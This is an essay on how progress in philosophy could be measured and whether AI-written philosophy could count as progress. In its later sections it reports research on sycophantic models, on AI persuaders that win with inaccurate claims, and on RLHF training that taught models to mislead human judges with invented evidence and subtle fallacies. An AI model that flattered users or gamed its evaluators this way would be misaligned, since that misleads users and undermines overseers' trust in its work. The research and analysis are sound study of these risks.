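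Given enough surveys, an outsider could measure whether philosophers' views are converging, but couldn't tell whether they are converging on the truth without knowing the answers. Herman Cappelen, one of the optimists whom Dellsén and colleagues discuss, thinks that convergence doesn't matter, because if one member of a search party finds the gold coin in the haystack, the party has found it. But the comparison works only if the other members can recognise gold, and the hundreds of philosophers who claim to have found answers disagree about how to test them.

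### Is agreement evidence of truth?

If agreement did indicate truth, surveys could stand in for the missing answer key. Smith approaches this through social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose $n$ people, an odd number, vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a probability $p$ of being right. Then

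$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If 101 independent voters each have probability $p = 0.6$ of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If $p = 0.4$, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so a large group of incompetent voters is less likely to be right than one of its members alone.

The theorem requires independence and competence. Independence means that people don't vote a certain way just because others do. Philosophers influence one another constantly, but Smith thinks they weigh the arguments for themselves, and later versions of the theorem allow for that much influence. However, she finds no good reason to believe that philosophers' average competence on a typical question exceeds one half.

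Her evidence comes from psychology. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Later work found that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias. If philosophers mostly become more confident of what they already believed, their competence depends on how many started out right, which nobody can tell without already knowing the answers. Bias might be weaker on questions that few people care about in advance, but philosophers form attachments to those early too. G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his generation at Oxford accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of those who studied at Harvard rejected it. Their views also don't look independent, and the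 same problem affects agreement among language models that have learned from much the same text.

Smith accepts that scientists are just as biased as philosophers. But scientists agree more about what counts as evidence, and they can keep collecting data until a theory becomes too hard to defend, as happened to the phlogiston theory of combustion. She concludes that agreement among philosophers generally gives no reason to believe what they agree on, although there may be exceptions, such as the existence of the external world.

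An obvious reply is that her evidence shows philosophers are stubborn, and stubborn people can still be right more often than a coin. Suppose 90% of them never leave their starting view, half of the starting views are right, and the other 10% follow the arguments and end up right 60% of the time. Their average chance of being right is then $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.51$, and a majority of 2,001 independent voters would be right about 81% of the time. But this result is sensitive to the share of starting views that are right. If only 45% are, the average drops to 0.465 and the majority is almost always wrong.

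A better reply is to look at philosophers who changed their minds. If bias keeps philosophers attached to the views they started with, it can't explain why people from opposite camps would come to agree. Laurence BonJour gave up the theory of justification he was known for defending, and Frank Jackson gave up his own famous argument against physicalism. Smith mentions both and treats them, fairly enough, as exceptions to a tendency. But such exceptions provide information that a headcount doesn't. A survey could ask philosophers what they believed as students and count the moves in each direction. If nearly all the moves on some question went the same way, in departments with different traditions, that would be some evidence for the view they moved to. It wouldn't be proof, because philosophers also follow fashions. Arthur Lovejoy complained in 1916 that an error discredited in one generation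 tends to come back into fashion in the third.

### Refutation and what it costs

Philosophers have had more success in showing that theories are false. The standard example is Edmund Gettier's 1963 attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In a version of one of his cases, Maria and Jon have applied for the same job. Maria has excellent evidence that Jon will get it, and she has counted ten coins in his pocket. She concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. But Maria gets the job, and by chance she also has ten coins in her pocket. Her belief was justified and true, but it was true by luck, and most philosophers deny that she had knowledge.

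Anyone can check that the case fits the definition. Whether Maria knew is a judgement, but researchers can ask people who have no theory to defend. Edouard Machery and colleagues asked people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States about such cases, and reported in 2017 that people in all four countries tended to say that the person did not know. This supports the verdict as a claim about how people use the concept of knowledge, and most philosophical intuitions have much less evidence to support them.

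Conclusive refutations like Gettier's are rare. In the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), David Lewis named only Gödel and Gettier as people who may have conclusively refuted a philosophical theory. Defenders can normally keep a theory by accepting something they would rather not. On this picture, philosophers mostly learn what each position commits its defenders to, and much of that is knowledge of what follows from what.

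Lewis himself provided one of the sharpest examples. It is natural to think that the probability of "if A, then B" equals the probability of B given A. Write the conditional as $A \to B$, and suppose that the equation holds for any reasonable probabilities, including those a person would have after learning B or learning that B is false. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(A \to B) &= P(A \to B \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \to B \mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B)\\
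&= P(B \mid A \wedge B)\,P(B) + P(B \mid A \wedge \neg B)\,P(\neg B)\\
&= 1 \cdot P(B) + 0 \cdot P(\neg B) = P(B).
\end{aligned}
$$

So the probability of B given A would equal the plain probability of B whenever A is compatible with both B being true and B being false. That is false for a fair die, which shows a six with probability 1/6, but with probability 1/3 given that it shows an even number. Defenders of the equation can deny that "if" sentences are true or false in the ordinary way, or say that such a sentence changes its meaning when the speaker learns something new. An outsider who knows school mathematics can check the derivation without having a view on which response is right.

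In the discussion under Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), A. B. Jimenez-Cordero calls this kind of achievement "result accumulation". Philosophers may not know which theory of mind is right, but they know which objections each one faces and which formulations fail. Much of this work consists of trying objections and variants until something holds up, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at it. That seems plausible, but any set of premises has infinitely many implications, nearly all of them worthless, and logic doesn't determine which ones matter.

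Daniel Stoljar rests much of his case for optimism on problems that philosophers have solved by rejecting a claim. In one of his examples, which Dellsén and colleagues set out, three statements cannot all be true:

- There are facts about what words mean.
- If there are such facts, people's behaviour fixes all of them.
- If there are such facts, people's behaviour does not fix all of them.

Philosophers now generally agree that the second statement is false, and Stoljar counts this as a solution to a problem raised by W. V. Quine. He also argues that Descartes's mind–body problem has an agreed solution. Today's mind–body problem is a successor to it, and because the two share a name, it looks as if philosophers have made no progress since 1641. So philosophers have answered big questions and can reasonably expect to answer more.

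Stoljar is probably right that progress is hidden when different problems share a name. But the solutions he describes mostly reject a claim that all facts of one kind are facts of another, and van Inwagen and Chalmers already grant that philosophers agree on negative results. For example, rejecting the claim that behaviour fixes the meanings of words doesn't explain what does. Much of the dispute between Stoljar and Chalmers is therefore about how much negative results are worth. An outsider can confirm that the three statements conflict, but not which of them to give up.

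### Questions that scientists take over

In 1688 William Molyneux sent John Locke a question. A man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell by looking which was which? Locke and Molyneux thought he could not. Leibniz thought the man could work it out if he knew the two shapes were in front of him.

In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported testing this on five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, within two days of operations that gave them useful sight. The patients felt a toy-like block and then tried to pick it out by eye from a pair. They chose correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used the same sense for both steps, they scored above 90%. Those the researchers retested later had improved greatly.

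This seems to support Locke, but the philosopher John Schwenkler objected that newly sighted patients may not yet see solid shapes properly, so they may have failed because of poor vision rather than a missing link between sight and touch. He suggested letting them move around the objects, or using flat shapes. The experiment didn't quite settle the argument, but it changed what the argument was about, and the next step was another experiment that an outsider could judge.

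A commenter under Kaufman's post thinks that cases like this explain why philosophy seems stuck. Whether matter consists of atoms and whether living things need a designer were once philosophical questions, but people stopped calling them philosophical as they became answerable. Chalmers agrees that this is part of the explanation, but points out that the new sciences often left the largest questions unanswered. Psychologists have not solved the mind–body problem and linguists have not settled what meaning is, so we still need to explain why those questions are so hard to answer.

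### Theories that fit more of what people accept

A philosophical theory can also improve by matching more of the judgements that people already make. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, present progress of this kind on causation as a glimpse of how humans and AI might work together. By one simple test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. But suppose Ann posts an invitation that her brother would have posted if she hadn't. Her posting it caused it to arrive, even though it would have arrived anyway, so the test fails as a definition of causation.

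Philosophers draw such cases as neuron diagrams, in which firing cells excite or block one another. Vervoort and Nikolaev turned 25 of these into plain text and asked chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, whether the last event occurred and what caused it. They report that the models already identified causes correctly in some cases that specialists dispute. They wanted a definition of "cause" to mark the answers against, but found none in the literature that worked widely enough, so they wrote one that matches the intuitive verdict on every diagram they studied.

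They judged correctness by intuition, using the verdicts in a 2013 book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall where they could and their own otherwise. They also used variants of the diagrams to find and verify the definition, so it fits the verdicts partly because it was chosen to. As a harder test, an outsider could collect people's verdicts on new diagrams, beyond the fifty or so the book discusses, and see whether the definition predicts them. This would also address the worry that the published verdicts were in the chatbots' training data.

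In his 2026 book *Problem Solving in Philosophy*, Vervoort applies a similar approach to free will, induction and Gettier's problem, and argues that his solutions maximise a quantitative measure of "solidity". Laas explains in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, an Estonian radio commentary on the automation of philosophy, that the method is to map the existing solutions and then look for one consistent theory that solves as many connected problems as possible. Vervoort thinks that LLMs already do the mapping very well and expects them to do more and more of the theory-building.

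A score of this kind depends on which accepted claims the scorer counts and how much weight each one gets. A philosopher who gives great weight to the claim that free action requires alternatives will rank a different theory first than one who gives it little. A theory could also fit everything people accept at a given time and still be false. For example, a theory of justice that fit common opinion when slavery was widely accepted would have been false.

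### Better understanding

Dellsén has argued elsewhere that scientists make progress when they become better able to explain or predict something correctly, even if they don't yet have the justification that knowledge requires. A simplified model can help with this because it leaves things out. By this standard, a clear account of why free will seems to conflict with determinism would be progress in philosophy even before anyone knows whether the two really conflict. Chalmers accepts that philosophers understand the big questions far better than they used to, but he thinks that settling for understanding means aiming lower, since many people took up philosophy because they wanted answers. Smith denies that understanding is second best, arguing that people who want to protect democracy have to get clear about what they are protecting.

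Readers' reports of feeling enlightened are poor evidence of understanding, but researchers can test what readers are able to do. They could give one group a model's explanation of the free will debate and another group a good textbook chapter, then ask both what each theory implies about a case that neither text mentioned, or which premise a given compatibilist must reject. Noichl, who used a model to map philosophical positions, wants AI to help people orient themselves in this sense, and researchers could test a map the same way. The test would measure how well readers understand the debate. Whether they also understand free will itself depends on which explanation is right, and an outsider again has no answer key for that.

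### If philosophy is not a search for answers

Everything so far has assumed that philosophers are trying to get something right. Kaufman thinks that colleagues who talk this way have misunderstood their subject. He objects above all to the view that philosophy accumulates truths and that only the conclusions matter, not how people reached them. After millennia of credible disagreement about every major topic, he sees no reason to expect truths to accumulate. Theories that philosophers claim to have refuted come back a generation later. He doesn't regard this as failure, because he thinks philosophy has more in common with literature than with science. In his view, a philosophical work expresses its author's history, outlook and voice in response to a subject, and nobody would ask which novelist got the right answer. Many of the topics, such as beauty, obligation and virtue, also presuppose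 feelings and perceptions that he says LLMs lack. He also thinks people do philosophy by talking to one another, and he is scornful of those who have two dozen colleagues down the corridor but prefer to sit alone with a chatbot.

Others in the discussion value philosophy as an activity. One commenter argues that working out for oneself why rape is wrong may change how one sees other people, while reading a machine's full list of reasons would not. Bloom quotes a philosopher who won't use AI in his papers for the same reason he doesn't look up the answer to the day's Wordle.

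Bloom finds this frivolous. He argues that nobody would respect a cancer researcher who turned down better methods because they spoiled the fun, and he thinks good work in ethics or metaphysics has objective value too. His reply somewhat weakens the comparison with a game. It does much less against Kaufman, who claims that philosophy's value can't be separated from who is speaking, not that philosophy is unserious. Chalmers objects more directly that philosophers, at least in the analytic tradition, spend most of their time putting forward theses as true and arguing for them, which would be very odd if they weren't looking for answers. Most readers of a great book also never met its author. Another commenter asks whether the value of Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room*, a book about free will, lies in its effect on readers or in the process by which Dennett wrote it. If it lies in the effect, a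 text without a human author could have some of the same value.

One long contribution to the discussion argued that an LLM is not a philosopher but can still change what philosophers notice. Another reader ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated it 100% machine-written. The contributor answered that even if that were true, it would not make any of the sentences false. Anyone who thinks only the arguments matter has to agree. Kaufman can say that the answer misses the point, because people who join a conversation want to know whether they are talking to someone.

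On these views, AI would make progress in philosophy by changing people. If philosophy is a conversation, a model contributes when it raises something that people take up and can't easily dismiss, and the complaint that earlier models were too servile to be good thinking partners is about what matters most. If it is a practice, the test is whether someone who has argued with a model for a year is better at stating and revising her own views without its help. Laas adds that Socrates questioned what everybody took for granted and Hegel offered a new way of seeing the world, and that neither was solving a problem. He thinks models may do both within the limits of their training data, but that whether they could found a new school of philosophy is open. He also suggests that the source of an answer can matter. Readers have some reason to hope that Epicurus's advice to pursue pleasure will work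 for them, because he was a mortal creature with a body reporting how life went for him, but they don't have that reason when a chatbot writes the same sentence.

### What a model's work could be scored on today

The easiest results to score are counterexamples to an explicit theory and claims about what follows from given premises. When the premises are stated, someone who rejects the conclusion can still confirm that it follows from them. Checking whether a result is new takes a separate literature search, since it may have been in the model's training data. The number of such results would be a bad target, because a model could produce thousands that nobody needs. It would be better to record whether the theory's defenders had to change it in response.

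Researchers could also score how well a model's theory fits people's judgements about new cases, if they collect the judgements first and keep them from the model. They should label this score as a measure of fit with what people think. Testing readers could provide a score for understanding, but would cost more. Predictions about experiments can also be scored, but few philosophical questions are ready to be tested that way, and the results may take years.

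Nobody can score closeness to the whole truth on the questions that matter most, because that would require already knowing the truth. Convergence among philosophers is too slow to measure a single model's work. It has a worse problem as a target, because the quickest way for a model to make philosophers agree might be to persuade them, whether or not its arguments are correct.

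## Why a convincing argument may not be a correct one

The history of philosophy includes convincing arguments, some correct and some not, as well as correct arguments that people resist and bad ones that hardly anyone believes.

In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege, who was trying to derive arithmetic from logic. Frege's system implied that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself if and only if it isn't, which is a contradiction. The argument was correct, and it convinced Frege within a week, although it undermined years of his work.

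Another correct argument concludes that a white shoe can be evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd to most people. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". Suppose someone draws an object at random from all the non-black things in the world and gets a white shoe. If there were any white ravens, they might have drawn one instead. So "all ravens are black" has passed a very weak test and is very slightly more probable. Carl Hempel made this puzzle famous in the 1940s, and many people still reject the conclusion.

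The argument for psychological egoism still persuades people, although Joseph Butler pointed out its mistake in 1726. According to the argument, people always act on their own desires, so everyone is always selfish. But a person's own desire can be for somebody else's good, as when a mother wants her child to recover.

Zeno of Elea argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise that starts ahead of him, because whenever he reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on. The argument is incorrect, and few people have ever believed its conclusion. But mathematicians had no rigorous general theory of how infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one until the nineteenth century. Readers were right to disbelieve Zeno's conclusion, but disbelief probably feels much the same when a conclusion is true.

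### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

Ordinary readers may be the wrong judges of an argument. In 2006, Peter van Inwagen proposed a test with better judges, which *The Problem of Evil* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes in detail. A supporter of some claim argues for it before an audience of "ideal agnostics", while an equally capable opponent raises objections. The listeners are highly intelligent, want to know the truth, have unlimited time, and start with no leaning either way. The argument succeeds if they end up believing its conclusion, while the opponent only has to get them to say "not proven".

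Van Inwagen rejected two stricter tests, under which an argument would have to convince every rational person or convert an ideal opponent. Hanna (2014) points out in *Philosophical success* that a neutral audience has the advantage of letting the supporter use premises that the opponent rejects. The opponent then has to give reasons against those premises instead of complaining that they beg the question. The two-premise argument that Ann does not sign her contract freely would still fail, because people who are undecided about free will have no reason to grant its first premise.

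According to *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), van Inwagen reaches his pessimism by first defending the test, then arguing from the disagreement among philosophers that no argument for a substantive conclusion passes it. In the second step, he treats debates among real philosophers and graduate students as a fair approximation of ideal ones. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this because the real participants are nothing like neutral agnostics. Evidence that philosophers mostly keep the views they started with strengthens that doubt. Their lasting disagreement may be due to stubbornness, even if some of the arguments were good.

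The test also leaves open how much evidence the listeners need before they believe something. Suppose they start out thinking a claim is as likely as not, and an argument convinces them that it is considerably more probable, but they still don't quite believe it. Van Inwagen would have to call the argument a failure, as the reviewer notes, although the listeners have learned something. Hanna would require less: an argument succeeds if the ideal audience would find that it meets the weakest standard of evidence that could give people knowledge of the conclusion, supposing the conclusion is true. He leans towards a standard such as "more likely than not" or "substantially more likely than not".

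Hanna says that success in this sense concerns evidence and rationality, not truth. In 1780 the fairest and best-informed listeners had every reason to think that physical space obeys Euclid's geometry. An argument with that premise could have persuaded all of them, but the premise is false if general relativity is right. Conversely, the longer argument about Ann could be correct and still leave the agnostics undecided, because nobody can show them that its third premise is true. So the ideal debate measures how convincing an argument is under very good conditions, which is a reasonable measure of how well the available evidence supports it, but not of whether it is correct.

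We could define ideal listeners as listeners who never accept a false premise. Passing the test would then guarantee that an argument was correct, but nobody could predict how they would vote without first working out whether it was correct.

### The argument from optimised approval

The people who judge a model's writing have limited time, and they have opinions of their own. The main worry about AI-written philosophy starts from there:

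1. If developers reward a system for winning approval, it will produce what its judges approve.
2. Judges' approval tracks correctness only imperfectly.
3. Training and selection exploit the difference.
4. Philosophy has no later check that would expose the mistakes.
5. So approval of such a system's philosophy is poor evidence that it is correct, and it becomes worse evidence as the system gets better at winning approval.

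Suppose, as an illustration, that a model writes 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are correct. A judge accepts 80% of the correct arguments and 20% of the incorrect ones. She judges four out of five arguments correctly, but she accepts 180 incorrect arguments and only 80 correct ones, because far more were incorrect to begin with. If better prose made the incorrect arguments more attractive, so that she accepted 60% of them, she would accept 540 incorrect arguments and the same 80 correct ones.

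| Judging | Correct arguments accepted (of 100) | Incorrect arguments accepted (of 900) | Share of accepted arguments that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| One judge, bad arguments polished | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Two judges, identical errors | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two judges, independent errors, bad arguments polished | 64 | 324 | 16% |

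After the polishing, an accepted argument is hardly more likely to be correct than one picked at random. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{incorrect} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})} \times \frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{incorrect})}$$

The odds start at 1 to 9. The judge's verdict multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4 before the polishing, but only by 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.3 after it.

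Requiring a second judge to accept the argument multiplies the odds by 4 again if her errors are independent of the first judge's, but it also rejects 16 more of the correct arguments. If she makes exactly the same errors, her verdict adds nothing. Real pairs of judges, whether philosophers or models, probably fall somewhere in between. Even with independent errors, a second judge barely helps once the bad arguments are polished.

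### Where models learn to please

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear even when that isn't accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. The usual explanation is premise 1. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a comparison of 11 models that, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

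Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, provide the best evidence against this explanation. They took three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and they gave every copy three tests:

- whether it abandons correct answers about mathematics and medicine when the user objects;
- whether it adopts the user's opinions on politics, language technology and philosophy;
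- whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice.

Before preference training, when the models had only learned to continue text and imitate example conversations, they already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the opinion test, even the copies that had only learned to continue text sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time.

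One model, OLMo 3, also got worse during the remaining training. Its score on the opinion test rose from 80% after training on example conversations to 94% in its final version. Most of that rise came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check. So replacing human approval with automatic checks on other tasks may not make a model more independent about philosophy.

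So rewards for approval do less by themselves than premise 1 implies, at least in small models. But the worry doesn't depend much on which training stage is responsible, because the reader gets the same flattering essay either way. Approval may also have shaped the models before anybody collected preferences, since people wrote or selected the example conversations and presumably chose ones they liked.

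Sycophancy can be hard to recognise in a philosophical discussion. In *Ravens and robots*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2026), describes trying out an objection to the raven argument on Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. He imagined a world with only one raven and one shoe, each of which may or may not be black. If their colours are independent, looking at the shoe reveals nothing about the raven. The model replied that I. J. Good had published a more complicated version in the 1960s without settling the dispute. It defended the majority view, that the shoe is slight evidence, and Quiggin refined his position in response. But he wrote that, "as is usual with LLMs", it eventually agreed with him.

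Whether it should have depends on how someone comes across the shoe. Suppose each object has an even chance of being black. If Quiggin looks at the shoe because it is the shoe, and it is white, the chance that the raven is black stays at 1/2. Suppose he instead draws at random from whatever is not black, and gets the shoe. That is certain to happen if only the shoe is non-black (probability 1/4), and it happens half the time if both objects are (probability 1/4 again). So the chance that the raven is black is now

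$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/8} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The first commenter under the post made a related objection, that the argument is about examining non-black things, not shoes. Quiggin's example shows that a white shoe isn't always evidence about ravens, but it doesn't affect the argument about random draws. He finally argued that nobody can derive such probabilities without some model of the world, which fits both cases. The program may therefore have conceded for a good reason.

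His account doesn't settle whether it did. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that genuine correction and capitulation look the same to an observer. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), some tests record how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure, but a quick change may be the right response to a good objection. A more informative test would be to start a new conversation, argue equally well for the opposite view, and see whether the model accepts that too.

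### What listeners and experts can tell apart

Premise 2 is hard to deny when the listeners are ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. It also moved them 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser by about 7, compared with a conversation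 on an unrelated subject.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The truth of the claims apparently mattered little, since inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

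These are associations, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy deliberately. The listeners were also paid survey participants discussing public policy with models instructed to persuade them. Nobody has shown that making many claims persuades a referee who has a month to read a paper. Philosophers have often argued that their training protects them from irrelevant influences, an argument known as the expertise defence.

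*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this defence on moral judgements about imaginary cases. In one case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. Both philosophers and other academics were more likely to judge the two cases alike if they saw the pushing case first. The order also affected whether the philosophers later accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that causing a death as a side effect of saving others is morally better than using a death as the means of saving them.

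In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the philosophers had simply answered too fast. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group were told to think about other versions of the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The study also varied wording, for example describing the same outcome of a disease programme by how many people it would save or how many would die. Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other participants. The effects were no smaller among those who had to reflect, who already knew the cases, who said their opinions were stable, or who claimed expertise on the issue. Other researchers have since confirmed the order effects, according to Daily Nous'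 *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021).

A defender of expert judgement can accept all this and still reject the conclusion people draw from premise 2. Expert approval only has to be good enough, and reacting to a case is different from checking an argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on mathematical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and that philosophy graduate students are better than several other groups at evaluating arguments. The defender is probably right about validity. A trained reader who goes through the argument about what Ann signs "necessarily" should catch the fallacy regardless of the order of the examples.

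Arguments in ethics often use a verdict about a case as a premise. An author can make experts more willing to accept that verdict by choosing which case comes first, even though the order gives them no additional reason to accept it. A model could benefit from order effects without knowing about them, since training would favour whatever order had received more approval.

### Training on approval

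The best-known experiment on premise 3 has not held up well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right. But people now accepted many more of the wrong answers:

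| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on earlier judgements of such arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and replaced obvious causal fallacies with subtle ones. The programs became harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which incorrect programs often passed.

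Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment gave the question-answering model almost no chance to learn the right answers. It cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was given none of the passage. They repeated the version based on general user preferences with a newer model, gave both the question-answering model and the reward model the full text, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the other two versions or the human judgements. They say they don't doubt the general claim, and that optimising for users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in released products.

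This is the most serious objection to premise 3. If the judge can tell which answers are right, giving right answers may be the easiest way to win approval, and training on approval will then make a model more accurate. In the corrected experiment, the judge has the full passage and can look up the answer. A philosopher who judges an essay on free will can check its steps and think of counterexamples, so she is better off than the reward model in the flawed experiment. But she cannot look up whether people have free will, so on the central questions her position is still closer to the flawed experiment than to the corrected one.

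Selection can also exploit the gap without any training. Suppose a model writes ten bad arguments for the same conclusion, and the judge from the example above has an independent 20% chance of accepting each one. The chance that she accepts at least one is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. An author who shows readers only an accepted argument will seem to have found a good one. A model may be able to replace the human judge in making this selection. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used records of online debates and votes to show that models could already match people at identifying convincing arguments, and that combining several models' predictions did better still. The study measured which arguments appealed to voters, so a writer could use the same method to pick the most persuasive draft without learning whether it is correct.

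### Whether later criticism would expose the mistakes

As stated, premise 4 is false. Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system, and Butler found the mistake in the argument for egoism. Philosophers have good reason to look for errors in one another's work, because a successful refutation can make a career. When a question becomes open to experiment, scientists may check the arguments too. A bad argument that gets past its first judges could still be found wrong ten years later.

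But criticism is slow, and it doesn't always work. Butler published his reply three centuries ago, and people are still persuaded by the argument he was answering. An objection is also an argument, so readers have to judge whether it is correct, and a model can write persuasive objections as well as persuasive papers. Clear counterexamples such as Gettier's are easier to judge.

Waiting for the effect of good prose to wear off doesn't solve the problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An editor who asked the referees again a year later might therefore get a less favourable verdict on a polished paper. But the follow-up doesn't show that people stay persuaded of true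 claims longer than false ones, so the referees might also have forgotten the merits of a correct paper.

Critics also have to be willing to read the papers. Quiggin expects journals to receive more and more AI-assisted papers that are plausibly publishable, until acceptance becomes partly a matter of luck. One of his commenters objected to spending more effort on reading a paper than its author had spent on writing it. If many philosophers feel the same way, some bad arguments will survive because nobody took the time to refute them.

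A weaker version of premise 4 is much easier to defend: philosophy has no check fast and reliable enough to correct the judges while a model is in training or an editor is deciding what to publish. If so, the judges' approval is weak evidence on its own. How weak depends on how often real judges accept bad philosophy from a model, which blind tests can only partly measure, and on whether those judges can be given a critic who makes different mistakes. The designers of debate between models hope to provide such a critic.

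## What tests of AI-written philosophy have found

### Picking out Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested whether readers could tell a model's answers to philosophical questions from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They further trained GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, on Dennett's works. They then put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best ones. Participants saw the five answers to a question together and tried to pick out Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

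The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers from the machine's 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%. Another 98 people, ordinary research participants, were asked which answer came from a human philosopher and did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose at least one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

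Even 51% overstates how often the experts recognised Dennett's answer, because some correct choices would have been lucky guesses. If experts who didn't recognise it guessed at random, with a 20% chance of being right, then they recognised it only about 39% of the time, since $0.39 + 0.61 \times 0.2 \approx 0.51$.

This was a striking result for a 2020 model, but it measured imitation. The answer key recorded who wrote each answer, not whether the answer was any good. Dennett was a compatibilist about free will, so if the model had produced a correct argument that determinism rules out free will, any expert would have known that he hadn't written it, and it would have counted as a failure. An answer that begged the question in Dennett's usual style might have counted as a success.

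Schwitzgebel and his co-authors describe indistinguishability as only an indirect measure of quality. It is still some evidence of quality, because experts would be unlikely to mistake an obvious blunder for Dennett's work. But the answers were short, which left little room for an argument to go wrong. A good argument can also fail the test, because readers may recognise a machine's text by its recurring phrases or frequent summaries.

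### Matching philosophers' opinions

A model could also resemble philosophers in its opinions. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) tested this on scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. The main opposing view, instrumentalism, is that theories are tools for classifying and predicting what people observe. In an earlier survey, Henne and colleagues asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate 30 statements about the issue from 0 ("This sounds completely wrong to me") to 100.

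Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, play each of these 535 people and rate the same statements. The instructions gave each physicist's field, years of research, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, and basic or applied. For philosophers, they gave each person's stated position on realism. The model was older than the published survey, so Pizzochero and Dellaferrera think it couldn't have memorised the results.

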